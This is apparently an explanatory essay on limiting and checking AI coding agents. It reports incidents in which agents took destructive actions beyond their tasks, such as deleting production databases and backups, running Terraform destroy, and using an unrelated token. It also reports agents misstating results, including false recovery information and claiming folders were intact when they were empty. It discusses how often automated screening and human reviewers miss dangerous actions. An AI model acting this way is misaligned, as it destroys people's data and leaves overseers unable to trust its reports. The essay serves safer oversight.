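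While the agent worked, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state file. He didn't notice the agent unpack the archive and replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. The agent then proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let the agent run it. The command deleted the whole platform, including 2.5 years of students' work and the automatic backups.

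Support staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded his support plan to get a quick response, adding about 10% to his bill. He now runs every destructive Terraform command himself and keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Each night, a program restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and checks that it can read the database.

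### A test task reaches live data

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database while an AI agent was working on a task in its staging environment, a separate setup for testing. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete live data. One request deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

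The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their reservations. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

The agent's written explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is only more output from the same model, so it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. The token's permissions are better evidence of why the deletion was possible. Crane writes that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its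 programming interface, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for both.

### Separating the errors

The agents and the users made different mistakes in the three accidents, but in each case the agent could delete live data that its task didn't require it to touch.

| Case | Agent's error | User's error | Missing safeguard |
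|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Ran destructive commands during a freeze, then gave false information about recovery | Didn't check whether development used live data | Separate databases and an enforceable freeze |
| DataTalks.Club | Replaced the state file and deleted more than the duplicates | Mixed two projects, left the state file behind and let the command run | Deletion protection and independent backups |
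| PocketOS | Used an unrelated token to delete a volume without being asked | Stored a powerful token where the agent could read it | A narrower token, delayed deletion and a recent independent backup |

Grigorev blames himself for his accident, although he had asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. A better model might have avoided the errors in the second column, but the safeguards that were missing would have limited the damage whoever was at fault.

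Anthropic lists similar mistakes from its own use of agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a codebase) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, where an agent pursues the user's goal by taking steps the user would not approve. It distinguishes this from honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as a private test copy.

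In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete every branch on the shared server that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic doesn't report what the mistakes in its examples led to or how staff fixed them. It responded by screening agents' actions with auto mode.

### Sorting actions by the damage they can do

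Two properties of an action determine how tightly to control it: whether someone can undo it, and whether it affects anyone besides the user.

| | Affects only the user | Affects other people |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Editing a saved file in a project with version history | Releasing an update that the team can withdraw |
| Hard or impossible to undo | Deleting personal files that have no backup | Deleting live data, leaking a secret, sending a message |

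Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the command. At Railway, the same deletion could be undone if made from the dashboard but was permanent if made through the API. Backups and delays can make many deletions reversible, which moves them from the bottom row to the top.

The owner of a leaked token can cancel it, but can't recall data that someone has already copied. Even reading a file can lead to harm if the file contains a secret, as the PocketOS case shows.

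Asking for approval every time makes little sense when an action is easy to undo and affects only the user. Claude Code's auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project without screening, because the user can review the changes in the version history. The user should save a version before the agent starts, since the history can't restore work that was never saved to it. A confined environment or a separate account adds little protection for simple edits, but both become useful once the agent runs commands.

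**Hard to undo, affects only the user.** The best protection is to run the agent in an environment where it can access only the files it needs, and to keep a backup it can't change. Watching the agent is less dependable. In October 2026, a Windows user reported that Claude Code had deleted 116 GB of personal files and projects over about 50 minutes while trying to clear temporary files. According to CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026), he tried to stop the task and got a message that it had stopped, but the deletion continued. Claude Code then checked that his main folders still existed and concluded that nothing was damaged, although the folders were empty.

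A confined environment also has to be separate from the files it is meant to protect. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) describes a developer whose test copy contained 614 folders that were links to his working files. When Claude Code cleared the copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The deletion also damaged the project's version history, which was on the same computer. A test copy on another machine, with no links back and no shared password, would have protected both the files and the history.

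Staged release suits actions that are easy to undo but affect other people. The team first gives an update to a small share of users, watches for problems, and withdraws it if necessary. Asking for approval once, before the release, interrupts people far less than asking about every step that led to it. The agent's account should be able to propose the release but not to skip the first stage. Withdrawing the update won't reverse a change to the data, so the team also needs a backup.

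An agent should normally have no rights to take actions that are hard to undo and affect other people. It can prepare the command for a person to run from a separate account, and a deletion should take effect only after a delay. Automated screening is a useful extra check but shouldn't be the only barrier. Staged release doesn't help with a single irreversible act, such as emailing a customer's records to the wrong person.

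Companies that rely on auto mode still make exceptions to it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's blog, describes three. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and its contents. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. These customer stories promote the product, but the exceptions are credible because they work against the sales pitch.

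### What each limit costs

No single limit covers every class of action, and each leaves some mistakes for the others to catch.

| Limit | Main cost | Mistakes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Asking every time | Constant interruptions | Dangerous commands that people approve out of habit |
| Asking only for risky actions | Someone must decide in advance what is risky | Harmful actions wrongly classed as safe |
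| Confined environment | Extra setup for each new tool or connection | Damage inside the environment or through permitted connections |
| Separate credentials with few rights | More accounts to manage, and tasks that stall for lack of access | Harmful actions within those rights |
| Automated screening | Computing costs, short delays and some blocked harmless actions | Actions that the screening model misjudges |
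| Tested backups | Storage and regular practice restores | Leaks, messages, downtime and data newer than the last backup |
| Staged release | Slower releases | Harm to the first users, and faults that appear only later |

In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, screening that blocked fewer harmless actions also missed more overeager ones. A fast filter runs first, and by itself it missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second step re-examines whatever the filter flags. With both steps, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of overeager ones. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the 95% interval for that 17% runs from about 9% to 30%.

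In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Clear instructions about what the agent may delete should therefore help. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says screening can also fail when the agent has too little information about its environment, and recommends using auto mode in isolated environments.

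Data from real use provide some evidence that screening reduces harm. Anthropic re-evaluated its usage data and found seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't requested in 2.4% of use in auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

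Backups need to be tested, which teams often fail to do. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a Swedish production that lost a finished season and had to edit it again from the raw footage because its backup had failed. Newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". A working backup would have saved the season in either case. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that a law professor recovered a year of lecture notes from the online storage service Dropbox after Claude deleted them.

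### One faulty command with different rights

Suppose a bank asks an agent to remove old test accounts from its customer database. The command should delete accounts that are marked as tests and date from before 2026, but the agent writes OR where it needs AND:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE is_test = true OR created_at < '2026-01-01';
```

The database has 40,000 accounts, of which 36,000 date from before 2026. It includes 300 test accounts, 250 of them from before 2026. The correct command would delete those 250 accounts, but the faulty one deletes 36,050, nearly all of them belonging to real customers.

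The expected-loss formula applies here with x set to 1, because the command does the damage itself and no attacker has to find the mistake. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 clean-up commands a year, 0.2% of them have a fault this serious, and a reviewer catches 15% of the faulty ones. On average, two commands a year are faulty and 1.7 run. The losses below are invented.

| Agent's rights | Faulty commands run per year | Loss from each (L) | Expected yearly loss |
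|---|---|---|---|
| Full rights to the live database | 1.7 | $200,000 | $340,000 |
| Full rights, with a tested backup | 1.7 | $20,000 | $34,000 |
| Rights to a copy only | 1.7 | $500 | $850 |

Only L changes from row to row, while the agent's error rate and the reviewer's care stay the same. The reviewer would have to catch about 99.8% of the faulty commands to bring the loss with full rights down to $850 by checking alone.

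The last row understates the expected loss if the bank also needs to remove the accounts from the live database. A person then has to run the command there, but can first check how many accounts the command deleted from the copy. A result of 36,050 instead of the expected 250 or so is hard to miss. If the person still misses one faulty command in ten, an average of 0.17 a year will reach the live database. That adds $34,000 to the expected loss, or $3,400 if the bank has a tested backup.

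The copy protects only against deletion and damage. If it contains real customer records, an agent that uploads it to the wrong place causes the same leak as one that uploads the live database. The bank should fill the copy with invented records wherever the task allows.

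## Helping people check where it matters

Limiting an agent's rights reduces the damage from uncaught mistakes, but people still have to catch some mistakes themselves. They often skip checks, or do them badly, even when they distrust the output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users. One admitted to knowingly skipping checks and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. In their later experiment, most participants did check the code and many still missed its flaws, which suggests that discipline is only part of the explanation.

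### Why checking lapses

In the experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent for six short tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a stated requirement but passed the tests that came with the task. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

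Participants did some checks beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases these were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should be zero, but the supplied example or a test with a cancelled charge might not. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

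Careful checking also takes time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the difference was repair time, so finding the defect probably added less than five minutes. But when the code is already correct, a developer who checks it carefully ends up with the same code as a colleague who didn't, only later. After enough checks that find nothing, the next one seems less worthwhile.

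Teams can resist this habit. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked pull requests by coding agents in public GitHub projects. The share that projects merged without any human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But they also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if projects began to require reviews while reviewers became less strict.

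Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises vigilance research showing that people watching for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of a similar effect with coding agents. In some tasks the failure was visible because the supplied tests failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure. If the pattern is real, a more accurate model will make its users worse at catching the errors that remain.

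People also judge answers by how they sound. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) checked answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear, which doesn't work when a model writes false statements as fluently as true ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several thought the chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". In another study it reviews, people with access to AI checked facts less when answering medical questions, and did worse. Neither result isolates the effect of fluency, since a chatbot also saves people the trouble of searching.

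Developers who review an agent's code also have to understand code they didn't write. One of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had only a "very surface level" understanding of an agent's code and spent a long time just changing a font size. Another compared understanding such code to reading someone else's handwriting. An agent that fixes one problem may also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again after each attempt. Many took shortcuts by reading the agent's plan instead of its code, treating passing tests as proof, or skimming. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

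Interviews can't show how many errors such shortcuts let through. The results of Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that knowing the programming language helps programmers fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

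Deadlines, and managers who reward speed, add to the problem. The evidence about deadlines comes mainly from interviews. In one, a student told Dissanayake and colleagues about accepting lower quality when rushing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates the danger of rewarding speed with an experiment on management consultants. The researchers deliberately chose a task that the model handled badly. Consultants who used the model finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, so a manager who only timed the work would have seen an improvement.

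### When a check is worth its cost

A person gains by checking an output when:

**cost of checking < error probability × detection rate × loss that person bears**

The loss is the average loss from an uncaught error, allowing for the chance that no attacker ever finds it.

Suppose a developer can test the bank's statement page with a second customer's account in half an hour, at a cost of $30. Suppose also that 5% of such pages let customers read each other's statements, that the test catches 60% of these flaws, and that an uncaught flaw causes an average loss of $10,000. The check then prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $300, ten times its cost.

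If customers bear 95% of the loss, through fraud and stolen identities, the bank loses only $500. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $500 = $15 to the bank, so the bank gains $15 by skipping it, while its customers lose an expected $285. With these numbers, the bank has a financial reason to check only if it bears more than 10% of the loss. The developer may bear even less of the loss, but will get all the blame for a missed deadline. Making the bank compensate its customers would restore its reason to check, and giving the developer paid time for the test would remove the risk of being blamed for a delay.

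The rule also shows why telling people to check more can fail. If the developer's test catches only 5% of the flaws, it prevents an expected loss of $25, which is less than the test costs. A better test would help this developer more than a reminder to check.

Lijo's model extends the rule to how long a person should check. If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/T), where T is the average time needed to find one. An error that gets through costs c minutes of work later, while an error found in time takes R minutes to repair. The worker should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of later work. If the model's error rate is q, this happens at:

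**V = T × ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = T ÷ (c − R)**

Checking isn't worth the time when the model's error rate is below q₀. In Lijo's example, T is 5 minutes, c is 600 and R is 10, so q₀ is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. The worker should spend about 12 minutes checking an output from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and about 4 minutes if the model is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the outputs still contain an error after checking, because the worker spends less time checking the better model. A better model therefore saves time, but it reduces the errors that get through only once its error rate falls below q₀.

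The threshold also depends on who loses the time. If customers lose nine-tenths of the 600 minutes, the worker's own c is 60, and q₀ rises to 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. The worker then gains nothing personally by checking even a model that is wrong one time in ten.

Misplaced trust does similar damage. Suppose the model is wrong more than 8.5% of the time, and a worker believes its error rate is a tenth of the true rate. In Lijo's example, this worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task compared with a well-informed one, but the total time, including later work, rises by 33.5 minutes. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the prompt understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

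Workers seldom know a model's true error rate on their own tasks, and a high benchmark score on other tasks is no substitute for measuring it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, a team would have to check 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors.

### What helps, and by how much

Some of the most encouraging results come from making AI output easier to check. Lijo cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes. A tool that reduces the effort should therefore get people to check more without appealing to their conscience.

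*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured the effect of an assistant that cites its sources. Reviewers decided whether debt-collection cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. With the assistant, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and they worked 24% to 34% faster, depending on the requirement. The comparison group had no AI, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the citations.

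Explanations can make people worse at checking AI answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways to check answers about a document: reading the document alone, with an explanation written by a language model, or with a short list of retrieved passages. The explanation made people rely on the answers more and miss errors, while the passages made them rely on the answers less. When the answer was a list or summary, accuracy was slightly lower with either aid than with the document alone. Helpful-looking pictures carry a similar risk. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts trusted wrong answers too much when such pictures came with them.

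Showing users a passage from the source lets them check a model's answer against it. For a software package, a link to the official installation page serves the same purpose. An explanation from the model gives them more text to take on trust.

**Feedback on planted errors.** Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, then gave them three more tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%.

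| Step reached on tasks with a silent defect | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

Participants didn't check more often after feedback, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Only the gains in the last two rows were statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. Everyone received feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Some participants also began to suspect traps, and that suspicion might fade at work. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

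The errors used to train reviewers should include subtle ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 55% of the ratings that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports that automated checks on database queries stopped at least 70% of each kind of planted error but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers.

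**Committing to an answer first.** Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied cognitive forcing, interrupting people so that they think before accepting a machine's answer. According to O'Brien and colleagues' summary, making people engage with the task before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance but took more effort. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that users also tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

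Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment with a language model was less encouraging. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with planted errors in three of the plans. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty work less often than the what-if group, but no group differed significantly from the control group. The questions also did not significantly change how often people rejected error-free work.

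The paper recommends the questions about assumptions, but its results are too inconsistent to support that. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work correctly. The experiment also doesn't test whether committing first helps, because participants saw the AI's plan and draft before they answered any questions.

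Committing to an answer first is still easy to try when the answer is short. For example, a person can write down how many accounts a clean-up command should delete before running it on a copy.

**Expressed uncertainty.** Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study which found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI expressed uncertainty in words. But O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting parts of the code according to the model's probabilities didn't change programmers' behaviour, although cues that flag likely errors can direct their attention.

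Warnings help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a model hedges half of its answers at random, a person who checks only the hedged ones will look at just half of the errors, and could do as well by tossing a coin to decide which answers to check. O'Brien and colleagues note that models are poor at signalling their uncertainty. Hedging on correct answers also leads users to waste time checking them or to reject them.

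The evidence for showing people fewer approval prompts, and keeping them for more serious actions, is mostly indirect. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and research on vigilance suggests that people do better when a larger share of the prompts are for dangerous actions. But any filter will let some dangerous actions run without a prompt.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and a person reviewing them catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as in Anthropic's test, or about 1.4. A filter then lets 9,500 harmless requests and two dangerous ones run without asking. The person now sees 498 prompts, eight of them dangerous, so the share of dangerous prompts rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 62. To catch 1.4 dangerous requests again, the person must catch 17% of the eight, the rate Anthropic's testers achieved early in a session.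 The filter saves 9,502 interruptions regardless, but it improves safety only if the person catches more than 17%.

**Smaller changes.** Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the size and spread of a code change affect how hard it is to review and how well reviewers find defects. Partly for this reason, developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews split work into small pieces that they could test separately. Splitting work creates more reviews, and a reviewer who sees only one piece at a time can miss flaws in how the pieces fit together, so someone still needs to test the assembled feature. For example, one change might remove an ownership check because the developer expects another part of the program to do it, while the next change adds a download link that bypasses that part.

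### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, override its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias, and providers must enable overseers to remain aware of it.

High-risk systems fall into two main groups. The first is AI for certain sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and policing. The second is AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as many medical devices and machines. A general coding assistant isn't high-risk just because it may write insecure code, so Article 14 doesn't cover most of the software work described here.

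The duties don't apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal, because people who know about a risk often still fail to check for it, as the engineers in Bappy and colleagues' sessions did. A provider could warn overseers and still leave them with checks that are too slow or too vague to catch much. The broader duty to design for effective oversight matters more, because it covers the interface and tools that determine how much time and effort a check takes. To show that its design works, a provider could plant errors and measure how many the overseers catch.

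## Dividing the checking between people, tools and other models

Feedback and better-designed checks can make people more accurate, but they don't give a reviewer time to read everything a coding agent writes. Most of the agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up.

The main argument for leaving most checking to machines is that they can check every change cheaply and don't tire. In Anthropic's test, the screening model stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers stopped 13.6%. Some companies already let a model decide alone. Meta's RADAR system, described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), uses a language model to judge whether a code change is safe enough to enter the codebase without human review, and requires a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10.

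An AI checker may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. If most of the code that both models learned from leaves out a safety check, both may fail to notice when it is missing. A checker can also lack knowledge that isn't in the code, such as an undocumented rule that bank customers may read only their own statements. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said AI review comments were incomplete half the time or more, and 32% said that incorrect comments can result from missing project knowledge.

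Each argument holds for some flaws, so a team needs to know which flaws each checker misses as well as how many.

### How a solver proves a flaw

Most scanners look for suspicious patterns and leave people to decide whether a warning matters. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tried to answer that question mathematically. Their tool, COBALT, also starts with patterns, but where it can, it turns the suspicious line into a formula. It then passes the formula to Z3, a solver program that searches for values that make a set of conditions true.

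One of the prompts is for a C function that reads n whole numbers from a file into memory. Each number typically takes four bytes, so the function first reserves n × 4 bytes. COBALT treats this product as a 32-bit number, which goes back to zero after 4,294,967,295. It then uses Z3 to check whether any n makes n × 4 smaller than n.

Z3 can return n = 1,073,741,825. Four times this number is 4,294,967,300, which wraps around to 4. The function would reserve four bytes, enough for one number, and then try to write more than a billion of them. The extra numbers would overwrite other parts of the program's memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control.

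The solver's answer proves that the arithmetic can fail under the stated assumptions, but not that an attacker can choose n or that no other code limits it. The result also depends on sizes being 32-bit. Most current computers use 64-bit sizes, and with those this n causes no overflow.

Blain and Noiseux built small attack programs for seven findings to show that the flaws were real. They report that six ended in runtime crashes, but their results list only four memory faults. The other two successes were a cracked password and an SQL injection, which are real weaknesses but not crashes. The researchers chose the seven cases, so the results don't show how many of the other findings an attacker could use.

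### Which of the study's rates to use

In the main test, seven models received the same 500 prompts. The study also reports results from an older test of five models on 50 prompts, which is why the rates differ.

| Test | Programs | Flagged by COBALT | Proven by the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 3,500 | 55.8% | 30.1% (1,055) |
| Older set | 250 | 64.8% | 36.0% (90) |
| Older set, with security instructions | 250 | 60.8% | Not given |

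The headline rate of 55.8% includes programs that merely matched a suspicious pattern. The solver proved a flaw, subject to its assumptions, in only 30.1%. The two sets used different prompts and partly different models, so the drop from 64.8% to 55.8% isn't evidence that models improved.

The models had explicit security instructions to guard against integer overflow, the wrap-around error described above, but memory flaws remained about as common. This is a counterexample to Secure Code Warrior's finding that detailed rules help, at least for this type of flaw in these models.

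Blain and Noiseux wrote 100 prompts for each of five security-sensitive areas, so although the prompts read like ordinary requests, they don't represent an ordinary mix of work. COBALT flagged 87% of the programs written for the integer arithmetic prompts, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for input handling, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography. Without the two low-level areas, arithmetic and memory, the average falls from 55.8% to 41.7%. The lower figure is a better starting point for a team that builds websites in Python, but it still applies only to security-sensitive tasks.

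The models included GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which was its maker's best at the time. They had to produce code without commentary, so they couldn't warn the user about risks, and they couldn't test or revise their work as a coding agent would. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of flaws models produce than of how much of a current team's code is vulnerable.

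### What scanners and self-review missed

Blain and Noiseux ran six other analysis tools on programs from the older set. Semgrep and Bandit, which look mainly for risky patterns, scanned all 250 programs and together flagged 19, or 7.6%. Cppcheck, Clang Static Analyzer and FlawFinder scanned the 87 C programs. CodeQL, which traces how data moves through a program, scanned only the 90 programs with proven flaws and flagged none.

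Together, the six tools missed 88 of the 90 proven flaws, or 97.8%. Semgrep flagged the other two programs because they used a text-copying function known to be dangerous, not because it detected the overflow. According to the paper, the tools miss these flaws because they don't work through the arithmetic for every possible input. That can't explain all 90 cases, because 22 of the programs were in Python, whose ordinary integers don't wrap around.

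COBALT chose the flaws behind the 97.8% figure, and most were of a type it was built to find, so the figure is not a general miss rate for scanners. The other tools would probably do better on a test of SQL injection or passwords stored in code. The result does show that a clean report from several scanners is weak evidence that C code handles memory safely. Teams can also compile such code with AddressSanitizer, which stops a program if it detects certain memory errors while the program runs. Blain and Noiseux recommend this. They also used it to confirm the memory faults they found, which undercuts their claim that only formal verification can establish exploitability.

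Each model was then asked to review the security of its own programs that had proven flaws. The models identified 70 of 89 programs as vulnerable (78.7%), with a 90th excluded because of a timeout. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o caught 12 of 18. A model can therefore recognise many flaws that it doesn't avoid when it writes code, so it is worth asking for a separate review.

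But every program in this test was vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The test doesn't show how often the models would raise a false alarm about safe code. A model's findings are unconfirmed until someone tests them.

### AI reviewers in everyday projects

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers responded to 54,713 review comments, including false alarms, by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

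These figures don't rank the tools by accuracy. Only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with 88% or more for the other two tools. Many of Copilot's other resolved comments were about documentation or alternative approaches, and developers may accept a documentation edit more readily than a change to how the program works. The strongest predictor of resolution was whether the comment included a code suggestion, which GitHub lets developers apply directly.

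A resolved comment isn't necessarily correct, because anyone on the project can close the discussion without changing the code. Developers also leave some comments unresolved even though they accept the advice, which Cynthia and colleagues found in 114 of the 470 discussions of unresolved comments they read. It is unclear which versions of the tools the study measured, because its reported cut-off for pull requests, December 2023, is a year before the newest tool it searched for appeared.

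Developers appear much less satisfied in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026). They rejected 56.3% of comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, accepted 36.4%, and discussed the rest. But the study covers only the 31,073 comments that received a reply, out of 332,693. Developers may have silently followed or ignored the others, and people probably reply more often when they disagree.

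Lin and colleagues' classification of replies may also have raised the rejection rate. A language model labelled most replies, with instructions to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer accepted the suggestion or called in another person. A developer who asked CodeRabbit to explain a comment could therefore be counted as rejecting it.

In 42% of rejections, the developer had made a deliberate trade-off or preferred another style, which doesn't mean that CodeRabbit was wrong. False positives, where the tool reported a problem that didn't exist, made up 43.3% of rejections, or about 24% of all comments with a reply. Comments about how the code works were invalid more often than comments about its structure and upkeep (35.8% against 25.1%), which is a bad sign for security reviews. The data end in September 2025, though, and acceptance had been rising by about half a percentage point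 a month.

None of these figures shows how many flaws the reviewers missed. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this. They had coding agents complete 113 tasks in three configurations, then used a model to compare each result with a reference solution and list the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewing the changes without this list, found 23% of the 882 problems on average. It found up to 30% when it also received an organised record of how the agent had worked.

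In one case, the agent had written that its new code would preserve users' custom settings. The reviewer used this record to decide what to test, then ran the code and found that the claim was false.

The 23% is not a detection rate for vulnerabilities, because a model wrote the list of problems and some may be harmless differences from the reference solution. When Luo and colleagues tried the same method on 100 pull requests reviewed by people, it recovered 81% of the human comments, so the list is at least a reasonable benchmark. The result gives no reason to think that a single AI review, even by a recent model, finds everything important.

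### Finding serious flaws at scale

Results look better when frontier models are used specifically to search for flaws. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 validated flaws, with people helping to confirm and fix them. In June 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits assigned dozens of its engineers to work with GPT-5.5-Cyber and other models on important open-source projects. According to the firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), they found hundreds of bugs in the first week, with 64 pull requests and 51 issue reports across 19 projects.

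This is strong evidence that models can find serious flaws that earlier checks missed, so a team that refuses to use models for review gives up a real benefit. The reports come from organisations with a stake in the results (OpenAI was Trail of Bits' partner), but outsiders can examine the public pull requests.

The counts don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the searches missed. A model can find hundreds of flaws across many large projects and still miss most of those in any one code change. An ordinary team may also lack the specialists who directed these searches and discarded bad reports. Trail of Bits describes overstretched maintainers separating real vulnerabilities from plausible false positives.

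SRLabs, a security research company, agrees that the Opus result shows a real capability, but argues that finding flaws doesn't in itself reduce risk. Users are safer only once the project's maintainers have accepted the report, merged a fix and released it. As models find more flaws, more of the work shifts to checking reports and fixes.

### Why AI-written repairs need their own check

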